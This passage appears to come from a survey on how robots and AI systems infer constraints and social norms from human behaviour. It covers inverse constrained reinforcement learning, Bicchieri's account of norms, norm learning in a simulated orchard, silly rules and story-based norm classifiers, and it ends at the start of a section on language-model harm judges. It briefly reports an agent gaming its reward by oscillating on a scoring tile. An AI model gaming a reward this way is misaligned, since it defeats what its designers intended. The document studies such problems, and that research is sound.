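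Shah's broader reply is that the method is only meant to prevent some bad outcomes and to learn more about people's preferences without asking more of whoever oversees the system. He doesn't want a system to treat the inferred preferences as a complete utility function, meaning a full account of what people value. Given that limited aim, failing to learn about oxygen is acceptable, because the robot does no worse than it would with the specified reward alone. A false preference is harder to excuse, because it can count against what people ask for. If someone asks the robot to make the building easier to enter, the weight it has inferred against ramps will count against adding one, the most obvious solution.

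## How can a machine learn what is forbidden by watching people who obey the rules?

A robot that watches Alice walk can see the routes she takes and the shorter ones she passes up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a cartoon in which two bridges lead to a goal. An agent trained in a simulator takes the lower bridge because it is shorter. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, and someone who knows about the lion takes the upper one. An agent that watched this person could conclude that it should avoid the lower bridge, even if it never learned why.

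In constrained reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a cost function. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward while keeping its expected total cost within a budget α. If α is 0, the constraint is hard, and the agent may never incur any cost. If α is above 0, the constraint is soft, and the agent may incur some cost as long as the average stays within the budget. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and a set of demonstrations, and looks for the cost function that explains the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues think this approach suits many tasks, because "do this" is often easy to write down and "but don't do that" is not.

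### The lawn and the corner

Suppose Alice walks through a park every morning, and the robot knows that she wants to reach the far gate quickly. With that goal and no constraints, the Boltzmann model sends 40 per cent of paths across a lawn. The robot watches ten walks and Alice never crosses it. If the lawn is allowed, the probability of this is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006. If the lawn is forbidden and Alice obeys the rule, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio in favour of "forbidden" is therefore

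(1 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 165

The park also has a corner that only 1 per cent of paths would cross. Alice never goes there either, but the likelihood ratio is only

(1 / 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 1.1

The robot would have to watch about 500 walks to learn as much about the corner as it learned about the lawn from ten. If it starts with odds of 100 to 1 against any particular patch being forbidden, then after ten walks it puts the probability that the lawn is forbidden at 62 per cent, and the corner at 1 per cent. RLSP had the same problem with the far-away vase.

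### Searching for the most likely constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this reasoning. Their model gives each path ξ the probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

if ξ respects every constraint in the set C, and 0 otherwise. R(ξ) is the path's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that C still allows. Forbidding the lawn removes paths from Z, which makes each remaining path more probable. For N demonstrations that all respect C, the likelihood ratio is

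P(D | C) / P(D | no constraints) = (1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

where p is the share of paths that the unconstrained model expects to break C. With p = 0.4 and N = 10, this is the lawn calculation. The most likely constraint is the one that rules out the largest share of the expected paths without ruling out any observed one.

Without further limits, this search has an absurd solution, which is to forbid every state and action that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Alice's ten walks would then contain the only permitted steps in the park. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the objective with a penalty on the number of constraints, which favours short lists. Comparing every possible list would take too long, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one constraint at a time:

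1. It calculates what share of the expected paths each candidate would rule out. A candidate is a ban on a single state, action or feature.
2. It discards any candidate that a demonstration breaks, and adds the one that rules out the most paths.
3. It recalculates the expected paths under the longer list and repeats the first two steps.
4. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between the predicted paths and the observed ones.

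After any number of rounds, the constraints this shortcut has chosen are guaranteed to rule out at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best possible set of the same size.

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it correctly identified constraints on features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would rarely make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that let it keep adding constraints, the algorithm matched the observed paths closely, but many of its constraints were false.

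They also analysed recordings, shared by other researchers, of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated people's reward by applying ordinary IRL to walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then located the obstacle, but wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. It also missed some of the obstacle's squares, because the ones it had already found made visits to them unlikely. The same thing could happen in the park. If every path through a flower bed also crosses the lawn, a ban on the lawn already explains why nobody walks on the flowers. A robot that has learned only the lawn ban may trample the flowers if it later gets permission to walk on the grass.

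In this work, a "constraint" can be a rule or a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry's examples include a speed limit and the most acceleration an engine can produce. Both limit how a car moves, and a robot that watches only the car can't tell which one is a rule.

### Learning constraints with a neural network

The original algorithm considers every state and action separately, so it can't handle continuous movement. One solution is to divide a continuous system into a table of small cells, as *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) does for a pendulum. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network, ζ, which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. A number near 1 means that the action is allowed. The gradient of the log-likelihood is approximately

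average of ∇ ln ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ ln ζ over the agent's own runs

Training alternates between the agent and the constraint. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can while avoiding what ζ marks as forbidden. The network is then updated to lower ζ in places the agent visits but the demonstrators don't. In the park, the agent first cuts across the lawn, so ζ falls there. If it next tries a shortcut through the flower bed, ζ falls there too. This continues until the agent's routes resemble Alice's. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

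In one test, an agent earned 3 points whenever it moved onto certain tiles of a circuit. The designers wanted it to drive laps, but it could score more by moving back and forth on a single tile. It drove laps when it was given constraints learned from demonstrations of proper laps. In two other tests, a simulated half-cheetah and a simulated ant could move backwards more easily than forwards, and the hidden constraint was a boundary behind them. The new method reached the demonstrators' level in all three tests, but so did a version of the imitation method GAIL that was also given the task reward.

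The two methods differed when the researchers gave the ant's learned constraint to two other agents, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple robot whose task was to move in a circle. These agents matched the expert only with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With GAIL's constraint, they never crossed the boundary but collected less reward than an agent that ignored the boundary, apparently because the constraint ruled out far too much.

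Both this network and Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rely on a formula that is exact only if each action has a single possible outcome. If the path is icy, Alice may slide onto the lawn, and the formula treats the slide as partly her choice. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with the same principle that RLSP uses, in which only Alice's choices earn the bonus for randomness. Leaving out a small tolerance, their objective is to

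maximize E_π[R + βH] subject to E_π[φ] ≤ E_D[φ]

Here R is the task reward, H is the entropy of the agent's choices and β is the weight on that entropy. The features φ might include the number of steps on the lawn. E_π is the average over the agent's runs and E_D is the average over the demonstrations, so the agent may not accumulate more of any feature, on average, than the demonstrators did.

The algorithm enforces this limit by giving each feature a price, λ. The agent plans with the reward R − λ·φ, and after each round of training the price changes:

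λ ← max(0, λ + η(E_π[φ] − E_D[φ]))

where η is the size of the adjustment. If the agent spends more time on the lawn than Alice does, the price of the lawn goes up. If it spends less, the price goes down, but never below zero. The algorithm can therefore learn that people avoid something but not that they enjoy it, which it leaves to the task reward.

Baert and colleagues compared the methods in a gridworld that sometimes moved the agent to a random neighbouring square instead of carrying out its action. As these random moves became more frequent, an agent using their method collected slightly less reward and broke slightly more constraints. The methods based on the older formula worked when random moves were rare but failed when they were frequent.

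### Forbidden or just unattractive?

All these methods depend on knowing the task reward. The ratio of 165 for the lawn holds only if Alice would otherwise cross it 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the lawn is allowed, but her dislike of wet grass lowers the reward for crossing by about 2.5 units, which reduces her crossings to 5 per cent. Ten walks without a crossing then have a probability of 0.60, so a ban is only 1.7 times as likely as no ban. A robot whose reward model omits her dislike of wet grass will still calculate a ratio of 165.

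Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both. For simplicity, they take the reward as given. The distinction between a constraint and a reward matters once a robot has its own task. If crossing the lawn would earn it 10 units of reward, a 2.5-unit penalty won't stop it, but a ban will.

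Watching Alice do different tasks helps because a strong enough reason can outweigh a preference but not a ban. On a morning when she is late for a train, crossing the lawn might be worth an extra 5 units. If she only dislikes wet grass, she will cross 89 per cent of the time. If she walks round anyway, and the robot knows she is late, that single walk multiplies the odds of a ban over a dislike by 8.8, which is as much evidence as about 42 ordinary mornings would provide.

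*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) makes a weaker assumption about what the demonstrators want. The robot is given the general form of their cost function but not the exact numbers in it, and safety constraints are assumed to be the same across tasks. The algorithm looks for a cost function and constraints that together make every demonstration locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it without breaking a constraint. For example, if Alice's path bends tightly round the edge of the lawn, cutting the bend a little would make it shorter, so something must be keeping her off the grass. A straight path would not need a constraint to explain it.

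Several combinations of objectives and constraints may fit the demonstrations. To check a particular spot, the algorithm assumes that the spot is safe and looks for a combination that still fits. If there isn't one, the spot is guaranteed to be unsafe. The algorithm then assumes that the spot is unsafe, and if no combination fits, the spot is guaranteed to be safe. If neither check gives a guarantee, the answer is "unsure", so the robot can tell a corner that nobody has tested from a path that people use. These guarantees depend on the true objectives and constraints having the form that the designer assumed.

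### Staying within what people have done

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, found a way to do without the demonstrators' rewards altogether. (David Lindner also led the work on Deep RLSP.) Their method, CoCoRL, summarizes each demonstrator's behaviour as a list of average feature totals, f. It assumes that every constraint is linear in these features, so it has the form

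w·f ≤ k

for some unknown weights w and limit k. If two demonstrators both respect the constraint, so does any mixture of their behaviour. For a mixture with a share q of the first and 1 − q of the second,

w·(q f₁ + (1 − q) f₂) = q(w·f₁) + (1 − q)(w·f₂) ≤ qk + (1 − q)k = k

The same argument works for any number of demonstrators and constraints. The set of all mixtures is called the convex hull, and every policy whose features fall inside it is safe. The robot can therefore search the hull for the best policy for a new task. It doesn't need to know why people behaved as they did, or even whether they were good at their tasks, as long as they were safe.

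Suppose a robot observes three drivers and records two features, the minutes per trip spent speeding and the minutes spent close behind another car. Alice's totals are (4, 0), Bob's are (0, 6) and Carol's are (0, 0). The rule, which the robot isn't given, is that the two numbers may not add up to more than 6. A policy with totals of (2, 3) is halfway between Alice's and Bob's, so the robot can infer that it is safe. A policy with totals of (4, 2) also obeys the rule, but the robot has to reject it because it lies outside the hull of the three drivers' totals.

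CoCoRL is this cautious because it assumes so little. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, some rewards and constraints would explain all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe. The hull is therefore the largest set that is guaranteed to be safe. If time in the corner of the park is one of the features, CoCoRL rules out both the corner and the lawn without working out which is forbidden.

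The guarantee also depends on having the right features. Suppose Alice drives to a party and stays sober, while Bob drinks and goes home by taxi. If the only features are "drinks" and "drives", a policy halfway between theirs drinks on half of all evenings and drives on half. An agent that drinks and then drives on half of all evenings, and does neither on the others, has the same averages. To exclude this agent, the features have to include "drives after drinking", which is zero for both Alice and Bob. In a small world, the designer can avoid this problem by using every combination of state and action as a feature.

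Lindner and colleagues also explain why a learned penalty can't always replace a constraint. Suppose a rule lets Alice cross the lawn on at most half of all days, and each crossing adds 1 unit to her reward. The best policy that obeys the rule is to cross on exactly half of them, which is what Alice does. An agent that maximizes reward crosses every day if the penalty per crossing is below 1 and never crosses if it is above 1. At exactly 1, crossing every day is as good as crossing on half of all days, so even this penalty doesn't reliably reproduce Alice's behaviour.

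The researchers tested CoCoRL in 10-by-10 gridworlds where constraints limited how often an agent could visit ten of the squares. Across 100 random runs of each experiment, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three methods based on IRL learned safe policies, not even the one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

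They then used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned from simulated cars that turned left or right, then had to drive straight on itself. It stayed safe, but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it couldn't find a policy inside the hull, the car stopped before the intersection and waited, which was safe but earned no reward. The IRL agents usually avoided crashes, since crashing also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances. They did even worse on new tasks, probably because a penalty that suited one reward was too large or too small for another.

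### People who sometimes break the rules

CoCoRL assumes that every demonstrator is safe. If one of them spends a minute on the lawn, a minute on the lawn is inside the hull and counts as safe. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards a hard ban on crossing the lawn if Alice cuts across it once in a thousand walks, because her walks would have a likelihood of zero under that ban.

A ban can survive an occasional violation if the robot expects some. Suppose that people who know about a ban still break it on 5 per cent of walks. Ten walks without a crossing then make a ban 99 times as likely as no ban, given that Alice would otherwise cross 40 per cent of the time. If she crosses once in ten walks, the ratio is

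(0.95 / 0.6)⁹ × (0.05 / 0.4) ≈ 7.8

so the evidence still favours a ban. But a rule that people break on 5 per cent of walks predicts the same behaviour as a dislike of wet grass that they overcome on 5 per cent of walks. Allowing for violations therefore makes it harder to tell a ban from a preference.

Gaurav and colleagues deal with violations by learning soft constraints, such as a limit of 3 units of energy per trip on average. Soft constraints suit settings where measurements are noisy or chance makes some violations unavoidable. They suit serious harms less well, because an agent that uses no energy on nine trips and 30 units on the tenth still averages 3 units per trip.

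Their method alternates between two steps, like the neural version. It trains a policy under the current constraint, then raises the cost of the policies it has found so far while keeping the demonstrators' average cost within the budget. In four small simulated tasks, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method and 0.12 to 0.31 for the version of GAIL. The method learns only one constraint. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if people perform a task badly, the method will learn a constraint that makes their mistakes look optimal.

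### Benchmark results

To compare methods, researchers need to know the true constraint, but nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow. For *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) therefore chose the constraints themselves and trained artificial experts to respect them. Their benchmark has five simulated robots that must stay out of part of their space, and two highway tasks built from recordings of traffic in Germany. In one highway task the car must stay below 40 metres per second, and in the other it must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles.

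The table shows how often the trained agents broke the constraint in 100 test runs. The last column shows results for Liu and colleagues' own method, which learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one, samples from that range, and makes the agent obey every constraint sampled.

| Task | Based on GAIL | Simple classifier | Anwar and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
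| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

No method was best everywhere, and a low violation rate can be misleading. The GAIL agent broke the speed limit least often but drove so badly that its average reward was −19.3, while the other three scored between −0.9 and 1.0. Baert and colleagues point out that even an expert that knows the rule can't avoid every violation on the highway, because the car sometimes breaks the constraint at the moment a run begins.

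These results are less favourable to Anwar and colleagues' method than its original tests, where it learned to respect the half-cheetah's boundary. Gaurav and colleagues tried the method on four small tasks, and it found the right constraint in only one and roughly the right one in another. They suggest that Anwar's team had tested it only on simple constraints, and that it may need more careful tuning for each new one. Each of these papers reports that its own method does best overall, so the rankings are less reliable than the finding that performance varies widely between tasks. The comparisons all date from 2021 to 2023.

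Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the demonstrators break the rule. They made the half-cheetah experts take random actions, so that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained a violation. The learned agents broke the rule more often as this share grew. Anwar and colleagues' method was the most robust, but it too did much worse at 80 per cent. Random violations are probably an easy case, because they don't depend on what the demonstrator stands to gain. People are more likely to cross a lawn when they are late, so they break the rule most often in the situations from which the robot could learn the most about it.

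Most of these tests use simple constraints on where an agent can go, and Baert and colleagues call for harder ones that involve several objects. The benchmark also leaves out constraints like the corner, which the task gives an agent no reason to break. Liu and colleagues set each limit so that, as with the lawn, an agent unaware of it would tend to break it to earn more reward. A gardening robot whose work takes it into the corner would depend on the kind of constraint that these methods are least able to learn.

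## How can a machine tell a shared norm from a personal habit?

A robot that has inferred that Alice won't cross the lawn still can't tell whether she has her own reasons or whether everyone who uses the park expects everyone else to keep off. The difference matters when the robot works for someone else. It can cut across the grass for Bob without upsetting anyone if the rule is Alice's alone, but a shared rule still applies when the robot works for Bob.

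The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates such cases by asking why people conform. In *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of her book *Norms in the Wild*, she defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that most of the people who matter to them follow it and that most of those people think they ought to follow it. A descriptive norm, such as a fashion, depends only on the first belief. A custom depends on neither. People put up umbrellas to stay dry, and they would do so even if nobody else did.

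| Why Alice keeps off the lawn | Would she keep off if everyone else crossed? | Do people object when somebody crosses? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom: the grass is wet | Yes | No |
| Descriptive norm: she copies other people | No | Rarely |
| Social norm: she also thinks others expect it of her | Probably not | Yes |
| Personal moral rule | Yes | She might, whatever others think |

All four would leave the grass untrodden, so watching more walks won't tell the robot which one it is. Other people's reactions are much better evidence. If onlookers object to half of all crossings when there is a norm and to 2 per cent when there isn't, a single objection multiplies the odds of a norm by 25, and a crossing that nobody objects to roughly halves them. Half is plausible for a strong norm. Bicchieri describes an experiment in which psychologist Stanley Milgram sent students to push into ticket queues,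 and people reacted very negatively in more than half of the cases. Apologies are also evidence of a norm, since someone who breaks a private habit has nobody to apologise to.

Seeing someone follow a rule when it is inconvenient helps less with this question. If Alice walks around the grass even when she is late for a train, she has more than a mild dislike of wet grass, but she may be keeping a promise to herself. If a dozen people who are running late all walk around it, they are unlikely to each have a private reason. It also helps to know who was watching, because someone who crosses the grass only after dark is probably following a social norm during the day, not a moral rule of her own.

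The most direct test is to change what people expect others to do. An experimenter can tell one group how earlier participants behaved, tell another group nothing, and compare their behaviour. A household robot can't easily run this experiment, but it can ask Alice what she would do if her neighbours all started crossing.

A robot that relies on disapproval to identify norms will see less of it in groups that keep their norms well, because people have little to object to when nearly everyone obeys.

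### Inferring shared rules in a simulated orchard

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that learn norms without seeing any sanctions. Each agent assumes that the others pursue their own interests within a shared set of rules, so it looks for times when the others act against those interests, for example by leaving an apple on a tree.

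The agents live in a simulated orchard, where eating an apple earns 1 point and each action costs 0.01. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them and more slowly as the nearby river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Each agent has its own territory and an appearance that marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". A newcomer learns the norms in five steps:

1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate norms, which the researchers generated by combining conditions such as "the river is more than 30 per cent dirty". Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean a dirty river within 20 steps.
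2. It gives each candidate a probability of 0.05.
3. For each candidate ν, it works out how the other agents would plan if ν were the only norm. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each action, P(a | ν).
4. When it sees an action a, it updates each candidate separately by Bayes' rule: P(ν | a) ∝ P(a | ν) P(ν).
5. It follows any norm whose probability reaches 0.95.

For the newcomer's probability that a norm exists to rise from 0.05 to 0.95, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 361. In a simplified example, a farmer next to a neighbour's apple can either take it, for 1 point, or walk on. Without a norm, the farmer walks on 26.9 per cent of the time. A prohibition subtracts 1 point for taking the apple, so the farmer walks on half the time. Each apple the farmer leaves multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.5 / 0.269 = 1.86, so ten are enough. A theft multiplies the odds by 0.68,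 which makes the newcomer less sure of the norm but doesn't rule it out, whereas Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would rule out a hard constraint.

In the main test, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who followed five norms. Within 300 steps it had learned 83 per cent of these norms on average, while methods that learn by trial and error need millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the norms it had adopted were real. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found several kinds of error:

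- The newcomer learned not to move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty. No such norm existed, but the other agents cleaned the river regularly and so avoided that situation.
- It learned overlapping versions of the same rule, such as one that applies when the river is 30 per cent dirty and another at 40 per cent. Because it updated each candidate separately, accepting one version didn't make the others less necessary. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a real constraint that another one already explains.
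- It often missed the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer took the farmer's failures as evidence that there was no such duty.

The group ate more apples and had fewer barren fields when its agents followed the norms. The researchers then tested whether norms would outlast the agents who first held them. They gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. A prohibition on over-picking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot all its obligations even with lifespans of 600 steps. A newcomer had at most one other agent in its role to learn from, and agents often abandoned a duty halfway because they kept changing which uncertain norms they followed.

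Agents that started with no norms also converged on shared ones, many of them useless. In almost half the runs, the group came to believe that nobody should move while facing east.

These agents never object to one another's behaviour, and any rule that everyone follows often enough counts as a norm in the model. This covers Bicchieri's first belief but not her second. The newcomer can tell a shared rule from self-interest if it knows what the others want, but it can't tell a norm from a custom it has failed to understand. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that future versions could let agents punish one another, which would provide evidence of a norm as well as a motive to comply.

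### Norms that depend on time, and norms that conflict

Some norms depend on what has already happened. For example, a robot may speak to someone only after a phone call is over. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach*, a 2017 paper on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning, reports an argument that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alone can't infer such norms unless each state records enough of the past.

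 The paper attributes this argument to Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at all future times" and U means "until". The rule about phone calls becomes

G (a person is talking → (the robot is silent U the person has stopped talking))

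Norms often conflict, and in standard logics of obligation a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by letting the robot suspend a norm for a penalty. Each norm has a weight w, and suspending it at time t adds a penalty of γᵗw, where the discount rate γ is 0.99. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and don't let people get hurt (40,000). The robot finds broken glass on the floor while someone is on the phone in the next room. It has three options:

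| Option | Norms it suspends | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the glass for one step | Cleaning, and a 1-in-8 risk of injury | 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001 |
| Vacuum up the glass | Avoiding damage | 200 |
| Warn the person and leave the glass | Probably interrupting, then cleaning for good | 3.96 + 100 = 103.96 |

The robot interrupts the call. This seems sensible, but it depends on weights that the researchers chose. If the weight on cleaning were 2 instead of 1, leaving the glass would carry a penalty of about 204, and the robot would damage itself to clean the floor.

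The norms and their weights have to come from somewhere else, such as instructions or observation. The method also becomes impractical as norms are added, because the robot has to consider every combination of norms to keep or suspend. Four norms have 16 combinations, and the orchard's 68 candidates would have about 3 × 10²⁰.

### What pointless rules reveal

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from "silly" ones. A rule is important if following it directly benefits somebody else, as with a speed limit, and silly if it doesn't, as with a dress code. The people who follow a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

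One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part of the arrow over a grill and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season, they carried 402 and used 9. An AI system that learned arrow-making by inferring its purpose might leave out the smoking and the dark feathers, which would break the group's norms. The evidence that these are norms comes from how the Awá treat the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. They mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

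Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its important ones. In their simulations, groups of 100 agents meet in pairs under randomly chosen rules, and only some agents punish violations. When an important rule applies, an agent gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise, so staying in the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. When a silly rule applies, the agent gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher.

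Silly rules can keep an agent from leaving a good group after one bad encounter. Suppose 60 per cent of a group are punishers, but a rumour has left members unsure of this. An agent believes what it would if it had seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers, so it estimates the share of punishers at 0.6. If it next meets a non-punisher, its estimate falls to 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, and it has reason to leave a group that is good for it. If it first has nine encounters under silly rules, it will see 5.4 punishers on average. Meeting a non-punisher then lowers its estimate only to 6.6 / 12 = 0.55, so it stays.

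The simulations supported this reasoning as long as signalling a willingness to punish placed little burden on members. After a false alarm of this kind, about 75 per cent of groups survived to the end of the test if 90 per cent of their encounters involved silly rules. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilized. When the share of punishers really had fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But when members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules only burdened them and made collapse more likely. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) finds that silly rules also help agents that learn by reinforcement.

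Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two mistakes an AI system could make if it ignores the distinction between silly and important rules. It might expect dress codes and speed limits to vary equally from place to place, although important rules usually change only for a reason. It might also treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. This works until the system can't follow them all and should give up the silly ones first. But if many robots join a group and ignore its silly rules, people may lose some of their evidence about whether the important ones still hold.

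### Learning norms from stories

Stories often show people reacting to a broken rule, and some are written to teach the rule. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the examples are already labeled. The researchers collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns and trained several models on half of the sentences.

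The best model, based on the language model BERT, classified 90.8 per cent of the remaining sentences correctly. Without this training, BERT managed 61.4 per cent. Twenty human participants scored 81.8 per cent, but this doesn't show that the model understands norms better than people do, because it had learned from the strip how its writers distinguish acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. The participants' task was also slightly different, since their instructions asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. In Bicchieri's terms, surprise is closer to a test of what people usually do than of what others think they ought to do.

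The model also worked on other kinds of story without further training. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) reports that it scored 83 and 85 per cent on two new sets of sentences, one from a 1920s book of plot ideas and the other from summaries of science fiction. However, the researchers had discarded the sentences on which human raters disagreed, which left 555 of 900 in the first set and 445 of 800 in the second. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model judges contested cases.

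Al Nahian and colleagues then used the classifier to guide agents in three small text-based worlds. In one, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery. The shortest solution is to beat an informant and shoot the robber, while a longer one is to do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. When the researchers added the classifier's score to the task reward, the balance was hard to tune, because an agent could neglect either the norms or the task. They got better results by letting the agent learn the task and then using the classifier to re-rank its possible actions at each step. The resulting agents completed their tasks and behaved in ways that people judged more normative. The wording of an action could change the classifier's output, so the researchers asked 50 online workers to write the descriptions instead of writing their own.

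*EgoNormia* (2025) tests whether models that process images and text understand norms in first-person videos. The models did worse than people, mainly because they misjudged which behaviour was sensible or which norm should take priority. Giving them relevant examples to consult improved their results. Newer models may do better, but deciding which norm takes priority is the problem Kasenberg and Scheutz handled with hand-set weights.

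A model might also pass such a test by recalling norms from its training text, even if it can't learn new ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) separates recall from learning by using 48 silly norms that are unlikely to appear in that text. Some are ordinary writing instructions, such as using more than 400 words. The model joins a community's debates, where nobody states the norms, and has to infer them from how the members interact.

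### Harms that norms permit

A robot could learn a group's norms perfectly and still do harm, because some norms are harmful. Bicchieri discusses female genital cutting and child marriage, which families may continue because they expect others to condemn them if they stop. Such norms can survive even when few people support them. In Burkina Faso in 2006, 72.5 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting, but only 11.1 per cent supported the practice. In Chad in 2004, the figures were much closer, at 44.9 and 49.4 per cent.

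Pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately dislike a norm but each believes that the others support it, may explain such a gap. The survey can't confirm this because it recorded what women thought of the practice, not what they believed others thought. Some may have known that others disliked it too but had no choice. A robot that watched only behaviour and punishment would infer a strong norm in either case.

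Norms may also leave outsiders unprotected. Bicchieri gives the example of Brazilian favelas whose residents punish theft within their group but not theft from outsiders. In the orchard, the agents' norms keep the river clean because dirt in the river slows the growth of their apples. If the dirt harmed only people downstream, the group might never develop a rule against it, and a newcomer would have no such rule to learn.

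When groups disagree, the robot has to decide whose norms apply. The *Goofus & Gallant* model learned American values, and Frazier and colleagues suggest training on other stories for other cultures. Such training doesn't help a robot that serves two families with different norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method could weigh one family's norms against the other's, but the families might not agree on the weights.

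New situations are difficult because nobody has yet followed a norm, broken one or objected. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes treating a rule as a stored answer to what the people affected would agree to. A system could then reconsider that question when circumstances change. For example, a sign may reserve a road for emergency vehicles, but the reason for obeying it disappears once the emergency is over. The paper acknowledges that interpreting human rules is still difficult for even the most advanced systems.

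In a broader reply to these objections, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that people can state norms in words, debate them and change them, which is much harder to do with a table of reward weights. They suggest that machines should follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones and help reach agreement on new rules when it is worth the effort. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues for training models on written principles, because people can inspect and revise them.

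This is a good reason to prefer explicit norms, but it assumes that the people a norm harms can take part in the argument. Outsiders often can't, and under pluralistic ignorance even members keep quiet. Bicchieri argues that telling people what others really think isn't enough to end a social norm, because they also need to believe that nobody will punish them for abandoning it. A robot that visibly follows such a norm, or objects when somebody breaks it, could make that harder to believe.

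## How is a language model used to judge harm?

A robot that learns from the state of the room or from people's behaviour can only learn about things people have had a chance to do. A language model can rate an action that nobody in the house has taken, because people have written about similar actions. A harm judge is a language model that rates, compares or vetoes actions. The procedure has four steps, and each can fail.

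| Step | In the vase example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation and the planned action | "The robot will walk straight to the purple door" | The description leaves out the vase |
| Predict the consequences | The robot will knock the vase over and break it | The prediction misses an effect, especially a delayed or indirect one |
| Rate the outcome, or compare it with others | −3 on a scale from −10 to 10 | The scale, the wording or the model's values distort the rating |
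| Use the answer | A penalty in training, a choice between plans or a veto | The task reward outweighs the penalty, both plans are bad, or the veto stops harmless work |

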